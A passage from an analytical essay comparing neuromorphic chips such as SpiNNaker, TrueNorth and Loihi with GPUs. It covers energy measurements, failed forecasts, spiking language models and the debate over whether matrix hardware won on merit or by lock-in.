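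SpiNNaker's designers had expected one-millisecond time steps and fewer connections. With 0.1-millisecond steps, each core could handle only 80 neurons, and the machine had to run 20 times slower than real time, with thousands of cores using power throughout.

Rhodes and colleagues then rewrote the software so that some cores updated neurons while others processed synapses, and spread the model over 12 boards with about 10,000 working cores. SpiNNaker became the first machine to run the model in real time, and it did so for 12 hours. To keep up, it discarded spikes that it couldn't process before the next step. This lost between 0.8% and 3% of synaptic events, but the network's overall activity still closely matched the reference simulation. SpiNNaker's energy use fell by about 90%, to roughly the level of the GPUs. Idle power accounted for around 70% of what remained.

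Better software put SpiNNaker ahead of the GPUs in speed within a year. Pipa and colleagues say that supercomputers and GPUs later achieved similar results using much newer technology. SpiNNaker deserves credit for doing it with chips made by an old 130-nanometre process. But it was built for this kind of work, and it did not use clearly less energy than a GPU, which was designed for video games.

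This doesn't settle the efficiency claim for every neuromorphic chip, because custom chips such as TrueNorth use far less energy, as Knight and Nowotny point out. TrueNorth uses 20 picojoules per synaptic event, 15,000 times less than the Jetson. But much of that saving came from building less capable circuits. TrueNorth couldn't have run this model, because it allows only 256 inputs per neuron and the model averages almost 4,000.

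GPUs can also simulate the more detailed neurons that Markram favoured. *Modernizing the NEURON Simulator for Sustainability, Portability, and Performance* describes running a model of a mouse's motor cortex, with 10,651 realistically shaped neurons and 38 million synapses, on V100 GPUs.

The second-generation SpiNNaker2 uses a 22-nanometre process and was meant to be ten times as energy-efficient as the original. The company SpiNNcloud now sells it and has worked on pilot projects with BMW and the chipmaker Infineon. BrainScaleS also has a successor, with better support for learning. Pipa and colleagues considered both promising but noted that they had played little part in the Human Brain Project's results.

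### Two different failures

The simulation missed its date, and lack of computing power doesn't fully explain why. SpiNNaker used about 590 watts to run the cortical model in real time. Scaled up to the human brain, that becomes roughly 200 megawatts if power depends on the number of synapses, or 700 if it depends on the number of neurons. The estimate is crude because it ignores the extra traffic between distant parts of the brain and uses much simpler neurons than Markram wanted. Companies now plan AI data centres that use more power than either figure. But nobody has a description of a particular brain's connections and their strengths, and a supercomputer can't supply one.

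AI also turned out not to need the simulation. Markram wrote in June 2012 that computers still struggled to use the context of a scene or to predict events from limited information. He argued that doing this without using too much energy would take "a radically new strategy", and suggested copying the brain. AlexNet appeared later that year, and language models now use context and make predictions extremely well without copying a cortical column, though Markram's concern about energy has held up better.

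The missed date for simulating a brain is evidence about how hard it is to copy a brain, but very weak evidence about how hard it is to build an intelligent machine. A forecaster who expected human-level AI to come from a simulated brain would have seen little progress between 2009 and 2023, and might have concluded that it was still decades away, even though AI was improving quickly by another route. Pipa and colleagues describe the same split inside the project. Its neuromorphic researchers became more interested in AI as the industry grew, but most AI work went to GPUs because nobody knew at the start whether neuromorphic hardware could support it.

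The project's leaders measure its success differently. On its closing web page, the Human Brain Project quoted its 2012 goal of laying "the technical foundation" for a new kind of brain research and said it had achieved this. That claim has some merit, since the original grant proposal promised shared computing infrastructure first, and only "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The project gave neuroscientists EBRAINS, an online platform with more than 1,000 datasets and a detailed atlas of the human brain. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* also emphasises personalised brain models for medicine. One of these models estimates where a patient's epileptic seizures begin, and doctors have been testing it in a clinical trial. Such models simulate the average activity of groups of neurons, which takes far less computing than simulating every cell.

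These tools are useful, but they are not what Markram promised on stage or in his 2012 chart. Pipa and colleagues praised the project highly but wrote that linking the brain's microscopic workings to behaviour was "in its early phase". In January 2024 the European Commission began a further €38 million project to develop EBRAINS until 2026.

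## Qualcomm's Zeroth and Intel's Loihi

Governments funded TrueNorth and the Human Brain Project's machines, but Qualcomm, the dominant maker of mobile-phone chips, spent its own money on neuromorphic computing because it expected to sell the results. In 2014 MIT Technology Review named neuromorphic chips a breakthrough technology, largely because of Qualcomm's project, Zeroth.

The magazine's reporter watched a small robot called Pioneer tidy a model of a child's bedroom. An engineer showed it where to put a Captain America figure, and it then took a Spider-Man figure to the same place without help. But Pioneer ran software that simulated a neuromorphic chip on an ordinary smartphone processor, so a conventional chip was fast enough for the job.

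Jeff Hawkins, who created the Palm Pilot and co-founded the brain-inspired software company Numenta, told the magazine that nobody could build effective AI in software alone. "You have to build this in silicon," he said. According to the article, imitating the brain on conventional processors was far too inefficient to be the basis of more intelligent machines. Its example was a 2012 Google program that needed 16,000 processors to learn to recognise cats in videos.

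In this argument, the necessity claim follows from the efficiency claim only if conventional hardware stays too expensive for anyone to build the larger system. GPUs made neural network arithmetic much cheaper, and companies then spent far more on it than anyone was spending in 2014. Hawkins was right in a loose sense, since tensor cores and TPUs are silicon designed for neural networks. But the article quoted him in support of brain-like chips, which AI did not need.

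### How Zeroth became software

Qualcomm (2013) wanted Zeroth devices to learn from feedback as animals do, process information with spikes, and contain a new kind of processor called a neural processing unit, or NPU. In one demonstration, the team used rewards to teach a robot to visit only white boxes. In *Neuromorphic Processing*, Gehlhaar (2014), who led the engineering team, expected the spiking design to use less power than conventional chips. He warned that programmers would need new languages and new software to place neurons on the hardware and route their connections.

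MIT Technology Review reported that the chips would not be available before 2015. In March of that year, Qualcomm (2015) instead announced a change of direction. It had shown its spiking tools to a small group of companies, and their feedback led it to add ordinary neural networks to the project. Qualcomm explained that deep learning kept producing the best results in pattern matching.

Within a year, the project's robots also went from simulated spikes to deep learning. In late 2014 the team demonstrated Snapdragon Cargo, which put toys away as an earlier robot had, but recognised them with a deep-learning network on one of Qualcomm's Snapdragon phone processors. Engineers would train these networks on large clusters of CPUs or GPUs and copy them to the phone. A little of the first goal survived, because the phone could retrain the last stage of a face-recognition network to learn new people.

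Zeroth then became a software product. Qualcomm's *Snapdragon Neural Processing Engine SDK First to Accelerate Deep Learning* describes it as a platform optimised for Snapdragon chips. In July 2017, Qualcomm released its deep-learning tools to developers, who could choose which of a Snapdragon chip's existing processors would run their network (Qualcomm, 2017).

Qualcomm did put NPUs in phones, but it dropped the original brain-like design and used them to run the same kind of network that runs on GPUs. Lilly (2026), in *Qualcomm’s NPU Upgrade Unlocks Massive 30B Parameter AI Models For Next-Gen Phones*, describes an NPU with circuits for accelerating Transformers. Gehlhaar had told MIT Technology Review that "we're running up against walls", because assistants such as Siri had to send their work to distant servers. Better conventional chips later let phones do such work themselves.

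Mead's approach had already succeeded in phones in a much narrower role. A company called Audience had sold hundreds of millions of noise-suppression chips based on the cochlea, including for phones from Apple and Samsung. The magazine called the chip the only arguably neuromorphic processor to have sold in such numbers.

### Forecasts with dates

Many predictions from this period are too vague to score. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Tech 2015* said neuromorphic technology "will be the next stage in powerful computing" but gave no date. IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* (2017) reported forecasts with specific timeframes. Optimists told the magazine that commercial products for server farms could appear in as few as two years. Steve Furber, who led the SpiNNaker project, gave five years for low-power components that could be used in mobile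 phones, and said he was 80% confident.

The optimists' earliest date was two years away, so 2019 was not a firm deadline, but seven years after the article Intel's largest neuromorphic system was still a research prototype. Furber's forecast extended to 2022. He predicted parts that phones could use, which is a much easier prediction to satisfy than one that phones would use them, and several companies now offer low-power spiking chips. He also said in 2017 that the field had no compelling demonstration of a high-volume application in which neuromorphic hardware beat the alternative.

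Bill Dally of Nvidia told the magazine that TrueNorth's demonstrations used an early, less accurate form of deep learning, and that its energy advantage disappeared once accuracy was taken into account. This was a reason to expect the alternative to keep winning. Dally was talking about a competitor's chip, and IBM's networks had come close to the best results on eight datasets, but he was right to compare the chips at equal accuracy.

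Market forecasts are easier to check. Kudithipudi and colleagues cited a prediction that sales of neuromorphic chips would reach $556.6 million by 2026. Digital Engineering 24/7 reports a later estimate from Jon Peddie Research of $87 million to $340 million in 2025, with growth of 50% to 52% a year. The fourfold range suggests that analysts disagree about what to count. Nvidia's revenue averaged $340 million every six and a half hours in its latest quarter. Even if neuromorphic sales started at $340 million and grew by 52%, they would reach about $517 million in 2026, below the earlier prediction.

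### How Loihi works

Intel unveiled Loihi, its first neuromorphic research chip, in 2017. It has 128 cores with 1,024 neurons each, or about 131,000 in total. Each core stores its neurons' voltages and weights in its own memory and sends spikes to other cores over a network on the chip. A core processes a synapse only when a spike reaches that synapse.

Unlike TrueNorth, Loihi can change its own weights. To do this, it keeps traces, which are numbers that jump when a spike occurs and then fade. Let *x* be the trace of an input's spikes and *y* the trace of the receiving neuron's spikes. A common learning rule is:

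when the neuron fires: weight rises by *a* × *x*

when the input spikes: weight falls by *b* × *y*

Here *a* and *b* set the speed of learning. Suppose *x* jumps to 1 when the input spikes and halves at every time step. If the neuron fires two steps later, *x* has fallen to 0.25, and with *a* set to 0.4, the weight rises by 0.1. If the input arrives just after the neuron fires, the weight falls. The synapse therefore grows stronger when its input tends to arrive shortly before the neuron fires, as an input that helps cause the firing would.

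This rule uses only information already at the synapse, so the chip doesn't have to send error signals backwards. But unlike backpropagation, the rule can't identify which connections in an early layer caused a mistake at the output. Loihi's users can add a reward signal, but a single reward for the whole network provides very little information about how to change millions of separate weights.

Loihi 2, which followed in 2021, moved towards conventional AI chips. Its spikes can carry whole numbers. In the small layer from earlier, with inputs of 2, 0 and 1, Loihi 2 could send one message worth 2 and another worth 1. The receiving core would multiply these by the weights and get 10 and 5 as before. It would fetch four weights instead of the six needed with simple spikes, the same number as an ordinary circuit that skips zeros. Mike Davies, who runs Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, said the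 new chip "started to blur the boundary" with traditional AI accelerators, according to Ward-Foxton (2023), in *What Is Holding Back Neuromorphic Computing?*

Intel also combined its chips into larger machines. Pohoiki Springs, built from the original Loihi and announced in 2020, had a capacity of 100 million neurons, according to Intel. Hala Point followed in April 2024, and BTW Media's *Intel develops the largest neuromorphic computer system* reports that it has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with 140,544 cores, 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

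Those figures work out to about 111 synapses per neuron. The cortical model that Knight and Nowotny ran on a GPU averaged almost 4,000. At that density, Hala Point would have enough synapses for only about 32 million neurons, so its neuron count is a poor measure of how much of a brain it could imitate. Hala Point also has far fewer neurons than the systems of more than 10 billion that Kudithipudi and colleagues expected by 2026. The largest entry on their own timeline, a SpiNNaker2 system, has 5.2 billion.

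BTW Media reports that Hala Point is up to 50 times faster than GPUs and uses 100 times less energy, but it doesn't name the task or the GPU, so these numbers can't support any conclusion about AI in general. Intel called the machine a research prototype and said Sandia National Laboratories would use it mainly for scientific computing. Davies gave a broader reason for building it, saying in Intel's announcement that the computing cost of AI models was "rising at unsustainable rates".

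### LeCun and Davies

By 2019 Loihi had revived an old argument about whether it was worth building chips for spiking networks. Vanian (2019) reported in *Facebook’s Chief A.I. Scientist Yann LeCun On the Future of Computer Chips* that LeCun presented his paper on deep-learning hardware on 18 February at a leading conference for chip designers in San Francisco. LeCun asked why anyone would build chips for algorithms that don't work. At the same conference that week, Davies replied that backpropagation only optimised a network and was not real learning, since no brain is known to use it.

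Davies's answer missed the point, because LeCun was asking about results, and a method can work well without existing in nature. Davies could have made a stronger case from LeCun's own paper. In it, LeCun called for hardware that handles one example at a time and for networks that use only some of their parts at once, and Loihi was designed for both.

A 2021 survey of results on Loihi by Davies and his colleagues found that ordinary feedforward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, gained little or nothing from running on the chip. The large gains came on other work, such as processing data from event-based sensors, controlling robots that have to adapt, searching graphs and solving optimisation problems with many constraints. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) nevertheless cites the survey among the evidence that spiking systems can use up to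 1,000 times less energy than conventional neural networks.

Davies and LeCun could each claim some support from this. Loihi had useful algorithms, but they weren't the ones driving progress in AI. Davies seems to have accepted part of LeCun's criticism, because he told Ward-Foxton in 2023 that training methods and immature software were still holding spiking networks back.

### Loihi 2 against GPUs

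Most recent tests compare Loihi 2 with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU computer for robots and cameras. Loihi 2 does best when data arrives a little at a time and needs an immediate response. In a test of removing noise from speech, *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) measured 1,128 microjoules per step on Loihi 2 and 36,528 on the Jetson, about 32 times as much. When the Jetson processed ten steps together, it used 3,720 microjoules per step, 3.3 times as much as Loihi 2. The Jetson also used 32-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights, so optimising the Jetson's program might narrow the gap further.

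Batching can reverse the result. *A Diagonal Structured State Space Model on Loihi 2* (2024) tested networks that read images as long sequences. When Loihi 2 and the Jetson both processed one token at a time, Loihi 2 used 100 to 1,000 times less energy. When the Jetson processed a whole sequence at once in a form that suits GPUs, it used 23 millijoules to Loihi 2's 1.8. With larger batches, the Jetson used 0.22 millijoules per image on one task and 0.96 on another, both less than Loihi 2's 1.8.

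The Jetson wastes so much energy on small networks because it spends most of its time launching GPU programs rather than running them. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) ran small spiking networks that classify sounds. At every time step, the Jetson had to launch three GPU programs, and each launch took around 10 microseconds. The networks were too small to keep the GPU busy between launches. Processing samples in batches, so that they shared the launches, reduced the energy per sample by up to a factor of 20.

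That test was also easier than the work Loihi 2 would do in a real product. The researchers loaded one sample into the chip's memory and ran it repeatedly, so the measurements excluded loading new data, which had slowed the Bell Labs boards so much.

Loihi 2 can use less energy than a GPU and still take longer to finish. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) tested a method that describes an image with as few features as possible. Loihi 2 used much less energy than a GPU in every setting. But when the features were placed at every pixel, the GPU always finished sooner, often by a large margin. With features at every second pixel, the gap was much smaller. The energy comparison covers only dynamic energy, which is the energy a machine uses on top of what it draws when idle. Idle power can matter a lot in practice, since a modern GPU can draw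 up to 80 watts when idle, according to *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025).

The fair comparison depends on the product. A hearing aid can't wait to collect a batch, so Loihi 2's advantage on single inputs applies there. A data centre receives many requests at once and can batch them. Intel now claims gains of "orders of magnitude" only for "small-scale edge workloads", meaning small jobs done on a device near the sensor. This claim is much narrower than the forecasts of 2014 and 2015, and the measurements support it.

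### Counting the data movement

Many published energy savings for spiking networks come from calculations that count only the energy used for arithmetic. According to the paper on space applications, moving data can account for up to 90% of the energy used to run a network on CPUs and GPUs.

Yan and colleagues also applied their energy model, which includes data movement, to two matched versions of VGG16, a well-known image-recognition network. They measured how active each version was on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The versions' accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point at every setting.

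| Time steps | Spiking network's accuracy | Its energy, relative to the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 90.7% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 1.41 |
| 6 | 92.9% | 1.82 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 2.24 |
| 8 | 92.9% | 1.97 |

The spiking network saved energy only at its least accurate setting, and then only about 1%. At seven time steps, its inputs sent an average of 0.57 spikes each, while only about a quarter of the ordinary network's inputs were nonzero. The spiking network therefore did more than twice as many operations, and it had to send each spike as a separate message. Its energy use relative to the ordinary network improves slightly at eight steps, because the ordinary network then has to represent nine levels, which takes four bits instead of three.

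These results assume that the spiking chip can reuse a fetched weight at every time step, which not all chips can do. They also come from a model, so a well-designed chip could do better. But the model explains why Loihi's measured gains depend so much on batching. Yan and colleagues took a typical spiking network and varied how many links a spike had to cross to reach its target core. Without weight reuse, the spiking network broke even at an average of 0.46 links. When both networks could reuse weights across a batch of 64, the break-even point fell to about 0.05 links, so almost every spike would have to stay inside its own core.

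### Spiking language models

The most ambitious recent attempts apply spikes to language models. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5-7B, a Transformer with 7 billion weights, into a model they call brain-inspired. They trained it further on Chinese-made MetaX GPUs. The converted model scored 65.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the original scored 74.2.

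In the headline result, SpikingBrain began answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times sooner than Qwen2.5-7B. The team could not run Qwen2.5 on a prompt that long, so it extrapolated from shorter ones. At 1 million tokens, the team measured a 26.5-fold speed-up on Nvidia H100 GPUs.

This speed-up came from how SpikingBrain handles attention, not from its spikes. Standard attention scores every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the computation. Some of SpikingBrain's layers process only nearby tokens, and others compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary, so doubling the prompt only doubles the computation. Other language models use the same methods without spikes.

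SpikingBrain's energy saving does depend on spikes, but the team calculated it for an idealised chip. Each value in the network becomes 1.13 spikes on average, and each spike triggers an addition that uses 0.03 picojoules (a picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules). Each value therefore takes about 0.034 picojoules, 85% less than the 0.23 needed for an 8-bit multiplication and addition. But by Lemieux and Overton's figures, fetching an 8-bit weight from off the chip takes 44 picojoules, more than 200 times the amount saved. The figures come from different generations of chips, but that can't explain such a large gap.

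The calculation is therefore a poor guide to the energy a working system would use, unless the system keeps its weights on the chip or uses each weight it fetches for many inputs. About 18% of SpikingBrain's channels sent no spikes, and not fetching the weights for those channels could save much more energy than lower-energy arithmetic would. An ordinary chip could also skip those weights, because a channel with no spikes has a value of zero.

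A second version appeared in April 2026. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-4B into a model with 5 billion weights, using fewer than 7,000 GPU-hours for the text and image versions together. This time they ran both models on 4-million-token prompts, using 32 H100s, and the new model began its answer in a tenth of the time. With 128,000-token prompts on eight A100s, it also began sooner, but then took 9 milliseconds per token, compared with 6.3 for Qwen3-4B. The converted model was also much worse at hard mathematics. Its reasoning version solved 33% of problems from the 2024 AIME competition, or 47% after further training, while the original's reasoning version solved 77%.

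The team prepared SpikingBrain2.0 for two kinds of hardware. On GPUs, it runs without spikes, using 8-bit floating-point numbers and the tensor cores. For neuromorphic hardware, the researchers designed a spiking circuit. In a detailed simulation, the circuit used 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for a conventional 8-bit circuit at the same clock speed, and took up 71% less area. The 47% reduction in power is an equal saving in energy only if both circuits finish the same work in the same time.

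A test on a real chip better supports the efficiency claim. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) ran a language model whose weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1, which removes most of the multiplication. Loihi 2 generated tokens three times as fast as an H100 running the same model and used at least 14 times less energy per token. The H100 processed prompts faster, and with long prompts it was also more efficient.

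The same researchers compared Loihi 2 with a Jetson running a different model, similar to Meta's Llama. After a 500-token prompt, Loihi 2 produced its first token in 99 milliseconds and the Jetson in 659. Both the chip and the model differed, so the test can't show how much each contributed to the difference in speed. The result is good evidence that a small assistant could respond quickly on a battery-powered device, but much weaker evidence about data centres, where an H100 would normally process large batches.

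### The chip announcements of 2026

This year's largest speed-up came from a very specialised task, reconstructing the folded surface of a patient's brain. In July, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported a chip that calculates inside its memory and did the task in under half a second. It was 50 to 478 times faster than systems using Nvidia's A100 GPU, according to Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*. The speed could help surgeons, but it doesn't show that the chip could run a language model.

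In November a team at the Beijing Institute of Technology announced a spiking system that classifies emotions from electrical signals recorded on the scalp. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026) reports that it used 97.5% less energy than EEGNet, a standard network for such signals, in a test on an FPGA. That is a fortyfold reduction, but using spikes only halved the estimated computation compared with a conventional network, so most of the gain must have come from other differences between the systems.

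Companies are also adapting their neuromorphic products to mainstream AI. BrainChip's *Sequora IP* describes a processor design that handles sensor data and generative AI on a device, without an internet connection. Qualcomm's NPU now serves the same kind of market. Jon Peddie Research says neuromorphic processors will not replace GPUs or NPUs, and expects them to find customers in always-on sensors that must use less than a milliwatt of power.

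Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture that may be neuromorphic, as Peddie (2026), in *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, reported on 3 December. Tan's benchmark is the brain, which uses 20 watts, while AI racks draw thousands of times more. This repeats Mead's efficiency argument, although a rack can serve many people at once, so the difference in power per user is smaller. Even if Tan's schedule holds, the architecture would arrive between 2036 and 2041.

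## Did matrix hardware win on merit or by lock-in?

GPUs have received far more funding than neuromorphic chips, so results so far may understate what brain-like hardware could do. The funding gap might explain why matrix hardware won, or investors might have backed it because it worked better.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) makes the best-known argument for lock-in. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds "because it is suited to the available software and hardware", not because it is better than its rivals. An idea can also lose because one thing it needs is missing. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s but struggled to make precise enough parts, and others had to rediscover its main principles a century later.

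Hooker's main example is the neural network. She dates backpropagation to the 1960s, and LeCun combined it with convolutional networks in 1989. Yet most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until the 2010s. She largely blames the delay on the von Neumann bottleneck in CPUs. The special AI computers of the 1980s were little help, because most suited logic programming. The popular programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also favoured symbolic AI, in which people write out knowledge as explicit rules.

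GPUs ended the delay by accident, since gamers had paid for their development. Hooker notes that a year after Google trained its cat-recognising network on 16,000 CPU cores, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

This history shows that unsuitable hardware can hold back a good idea for years, but Hooker overstates the effect. She writes that on CPUs "it simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers. LeCun's group trained such networks on CPUs in the late 1980s, and its networks were reading bank cheques within a decade. Google's cat network also ran on CPUs, at great expense. Researchers in the 1990s also lacked large datasets and good software.

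It's also hard to generalise from neural networks, since we blame their early failures on bad hardware only because they later succeeded. Plenty of other ideas that ran badly on the computers of the time were just bad ideas. Symbolic AI, by contrast, had the best tools for decades and still lost its lead.

### Money, tools and model designs

In *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026), the independent researcher Jaeho Seol applies Hooker's argument to Transformers and GPUs. He describes a feedback loop, and other work fills in the details:

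1. Chip designers devote a large share of each AI chip to matrix multiplication, because current models use it most, as *LENS* (2026) explains.
2. Programmers hand-tune software for the few operations that those models need.
3. Researchers prefer models built from these operations, because they run faster and allow more experiments.
4. Successful models attract money, which pays for more chips and software of the same kind.

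Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, ran into this problem while working on capsule networks. A capsule is a small group of units that describes one part of an object, including its position and orientation. Capsules ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs, which had no hand-tuned code for them. Software that writes such code automatically was unreliable. In one test, after an hour's search, its code for an ordinary convolution still ran at only an eighth of top speed. The best workaround Barham and Isard found for capsules used operations that the software already supported, but it copied about a hundred times more data than necessary.

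With an eightfold slowdown, a researcher with enough computer time for 80 experiments could run only ten, and would probably give up sooner. But this doesn't show that capsule networks would have won on better hardware. OATML's *Are capsules a good idea?* (2020), by a researcher who built a probabilistic version, describes conceptual problems with capsules.

Hardware also influences researchers who want to change the Transformer. *LENS* replaces two of the Transformer's standard steps, partly because they can take up a lot of chip area while doing little of the computation. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the Transformer's success to its fit with GPUs and proposes a rival for "Causal Hardware", which might exist one day. But the rival trains as a standard convolutional network so that it runs well on current GPUs.

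Seol's main evidence is that Transformers spread from text to images and sound. The Vision Transformer cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 square patches and treats them like words in a sentence. A convolutional network is built to assume that nearby pixels belong together, while a Transformer has to learn this from data. When trained only on ImageNet, the Vision Transformer did worse than strong convolutional networks, and it needed much larger datasets to match or beat them. Seol concludes that scale made up for the structure the Transformer lacked.

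This is a weak case for lock-in, because convolutional networks run very well on GPUs too. The hardware lottery may help explain why both kinds of network beat spiking networks, but it can't easily explain why one GPU-friendly design replaced another. The larger datasets were available, so doing better with more data was a real advantage.

Seol also argues that the Transformer works like the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and that AI should use different structures for vision, hearing and control. Brain anatomy can show that evolution used different structures for different jobs, but not that an artificial network would work better with them. Seol accepts that the hardware lottery doesn't prove that the alternatives are better.

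### The case for merit

Spiking networks don't need spiking chips. According to Jung and colleagues, GPUs have been the main hardware for running them in many applications. Researchers usually train them on GPUs too, with artificial slopes like those IBM used for TrueNorth.

The best of these networks have become fairly accurate. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, report that the spiking network QKFormer classifies 85.65% of ImageNet pictures correctly, which is comparable to modest Transformers of a similar size. But *A2SG* (2026) and *Advancing Direct Training for Spiking Neural Networks with Circulate-Firing Neurons* (2026) say that spiking networks still trail ordinary ones. The second paper attributes this gap to the limited information that a standard spiking neuron can represent and the inaccuracy of the artificial slopes.

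Poor hardware doesn't directly cause either problem. A slow chip makes a network take longer to train, but the same calculation gives the same accuracy. Slow hardware can still reduce accuracy indirectly, by limiting how many designs researchers try. So it could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Learning rules are a better test, because researchers can swap the rule while keeping the network and the task the same. Backpropagation sends its error signals, *W*ᵀ*D*, back through the forward weights, and real synapses have no known way to do this. Feedback alignment replaces *W*ᵀ with a fixed random matrix, *B*, so the signals become *BD*. Al Mubasher and Awad report that feedback alignment reached about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet.

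Another method, Weight Mirror, adjusts the feedback weights during training and had an error rate of 23.4%, against 22.9% for backpropagation. It came this close by restoring a weaker form of the symmetry between forward and backward weights. Backpropagation therefore seems to have an advantage beyond suiting GPUs. Chips like Loihi can run local learning rules efficiently, but nobody has found a local rule that works as well as backpropagation in large networks.

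Specialized chips also had two chances before the current boom, first at companies such as Bell Labs and Intel, and then in the neuromorphic programmes that began around 2008. In his 2019 paper, LeCun concluded that "specialized hardware does not enable new methods". He wrote that some of the chips were too inflexible and that others were built for networks with no proven practical use. IEEE Spectrum similarly called spiking chips "something of a solution looking for a problem". DARPA had been funding IBM's neuromorphic work for years when AlexNet, which Krizhevsky trained on two gaming graphics cards, appeared in 2012.

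But as Hooker points out, those cards were cheap because millions of gamers had paid for years of development. She describes Bell Labs' ANNA as a promising chip that failed because custom silicon cost too much to keep redesigning and had no consumer market. LeCun agrees with much of this. A year before Hooker's essay, he wrote that researchers' tools "fashion our thoughts more than we care to admit".

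People in the field still disagree about what those failures mean. Muir and Sheik (2025), in *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, admit to "several false starts" but expect widespread adoption now. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that software, training and a shortage of suitable applications are holding back the most advanced spiking chips. More money would probably improve the software, but it might not produce a better training method.

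Nobody knows how the competition would have gone with equal investment in both kinds of hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The evidence suggests that GPUs beat the neuromorphic chips of 2012 mostly on merit, because they could run the best training method known and the other chips couldn't. There is much less evidence about designs that nobody has built, and lock-in is a more plausible explanation for their absence. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million, so few people can afford to test an unusual one.

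Hooker was too pessimistic about building larger networks. She thought the gains were getting smaller and smaller, and compared trying to reach human-like intelligence this way to building a ladder to the moon. Much larger training runs have since produced far more capable models. She still disagrees that scale is enough, according to Fortune (2026). She also now has a commercial interest in the question, because her start-up, Adaption Labs, is developing models that keep learning after training.

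### Brain-like features in mainstream AI

Mainstream AI did adopt several features of the brain, but usually to save money or time.

Companies now train their largest models on tens of thousands of GPUs working together. Hooker cites essays from the early 1980s that used biological evidence to argue that neural networks would need massively parallel machines. But GPUs were developed for computer graphics, and unlike the brain, they reuse the same circuits for different calculations in turn.

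Engineers adopted low-precision numbers for AI chips because neural networks tolerate small errors and precise arithmetic takes more circuitry and energy, not because real synapses are imprecise too. In a simple 4-bit format, each weight is a whole number from −8 to 7, multiplied by a scale that many weights share. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 4 × 0.1, or 0.4. The weight is slightly wrong, but the chip moves only a quarter as much data as it would for a 16-bit number. Nvidia's Rubin does nearly nine times as many operations a second with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

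Some matrix hardware now keeps memory close to the arithmetic. Google's TPU 8i, for example, has a large on-chip memory. Xu and colleagues describe research that goes further by combining arithmetic circuits with the memory. Neuromorphic engineers took the idea of keeping memory and arithmetic together from the synapse, while designers of matrix hardware wanted to move less data.

**Activating only part of a network.** LeCun wrote that neurons are at 2% of their maximum activity on average, and predicted that large AI systems would also leave most of their units inactive. A mixture of experts does this in blocks. A small network called a router scores a set of sub-networks, the experts, for each token and sends the token to the best few. If *x* is the list of numbers representing the token, the layer's output is:

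*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*), added up over the chosen experts

Here *E*ᵢ(*x*) is expert *i*'s output and *g*ᵢ is the router's multiplier for that output. Suppose a layer has eight experts with 100 million weights each, and the router picks two. The layer stores 800 million weights but uses 200 million for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion per token, or 5.5%.

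The saving makes batching harder. If 512 tokens enter the eight-expert layer, each expert receives 128 on average, so the chip uses each fetched weight 128 times instead of 512. Companies can compensate with batches four times as large. Each expert still multiplies ordinary matrices, whereas in a spiking network individual neurons are inactive in irregular patterns that GPUs handle badly.

Mixture of experts spread because it let companies build larger models without a matching rise in computation. Seol doesn't count it as brain-like specialisation, because the experts usually have the same structure and differ only in their weights. He calls it an optimisation within the hardware lottery.

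Neuroscience influenced the design of networks more than the design of chips. LeCun says the visual cortex loosely inspired convolutional networks, which happened to suit GPUs. *Crossing the Cleft* argues that neuroscience ideas are more likely to influence AI if they fit into deep learning, because they can then run on fast hardware.

### What an untried design could change

If matrix hardware won purely on merit, a new kind of chip is unlikely to bring a sudden jump in AI. But if lock-in has kept people from testing better combinations of chip and algorithm, one of them could still produce a large gain, which would be hard to predict from the past record of GPUs.

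One such proposal is to build chips that compute with the natural physical behaviour of their circuits. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) proposes designing the algorithms and hardware together, instead of favouring whichever algorithms suit existing chips. This resembles Mead's original idea, applied to a wider range of computations. New chips would take years to develop, but researchers could discover a better learning rule on the GPUs they already have, so it could arrive with less warning.

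Al Mubasher and Awad say they would revise their view if a learning rule that uses only information available at each synapse matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet dataset or a GPT-class language model, with a similar amount of training computation. Chips that can change their own weights, such as Loihi, might then be able to train large networks as well as run them.

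## Moravec and Kurzweil: dating AI by the brain's computing power

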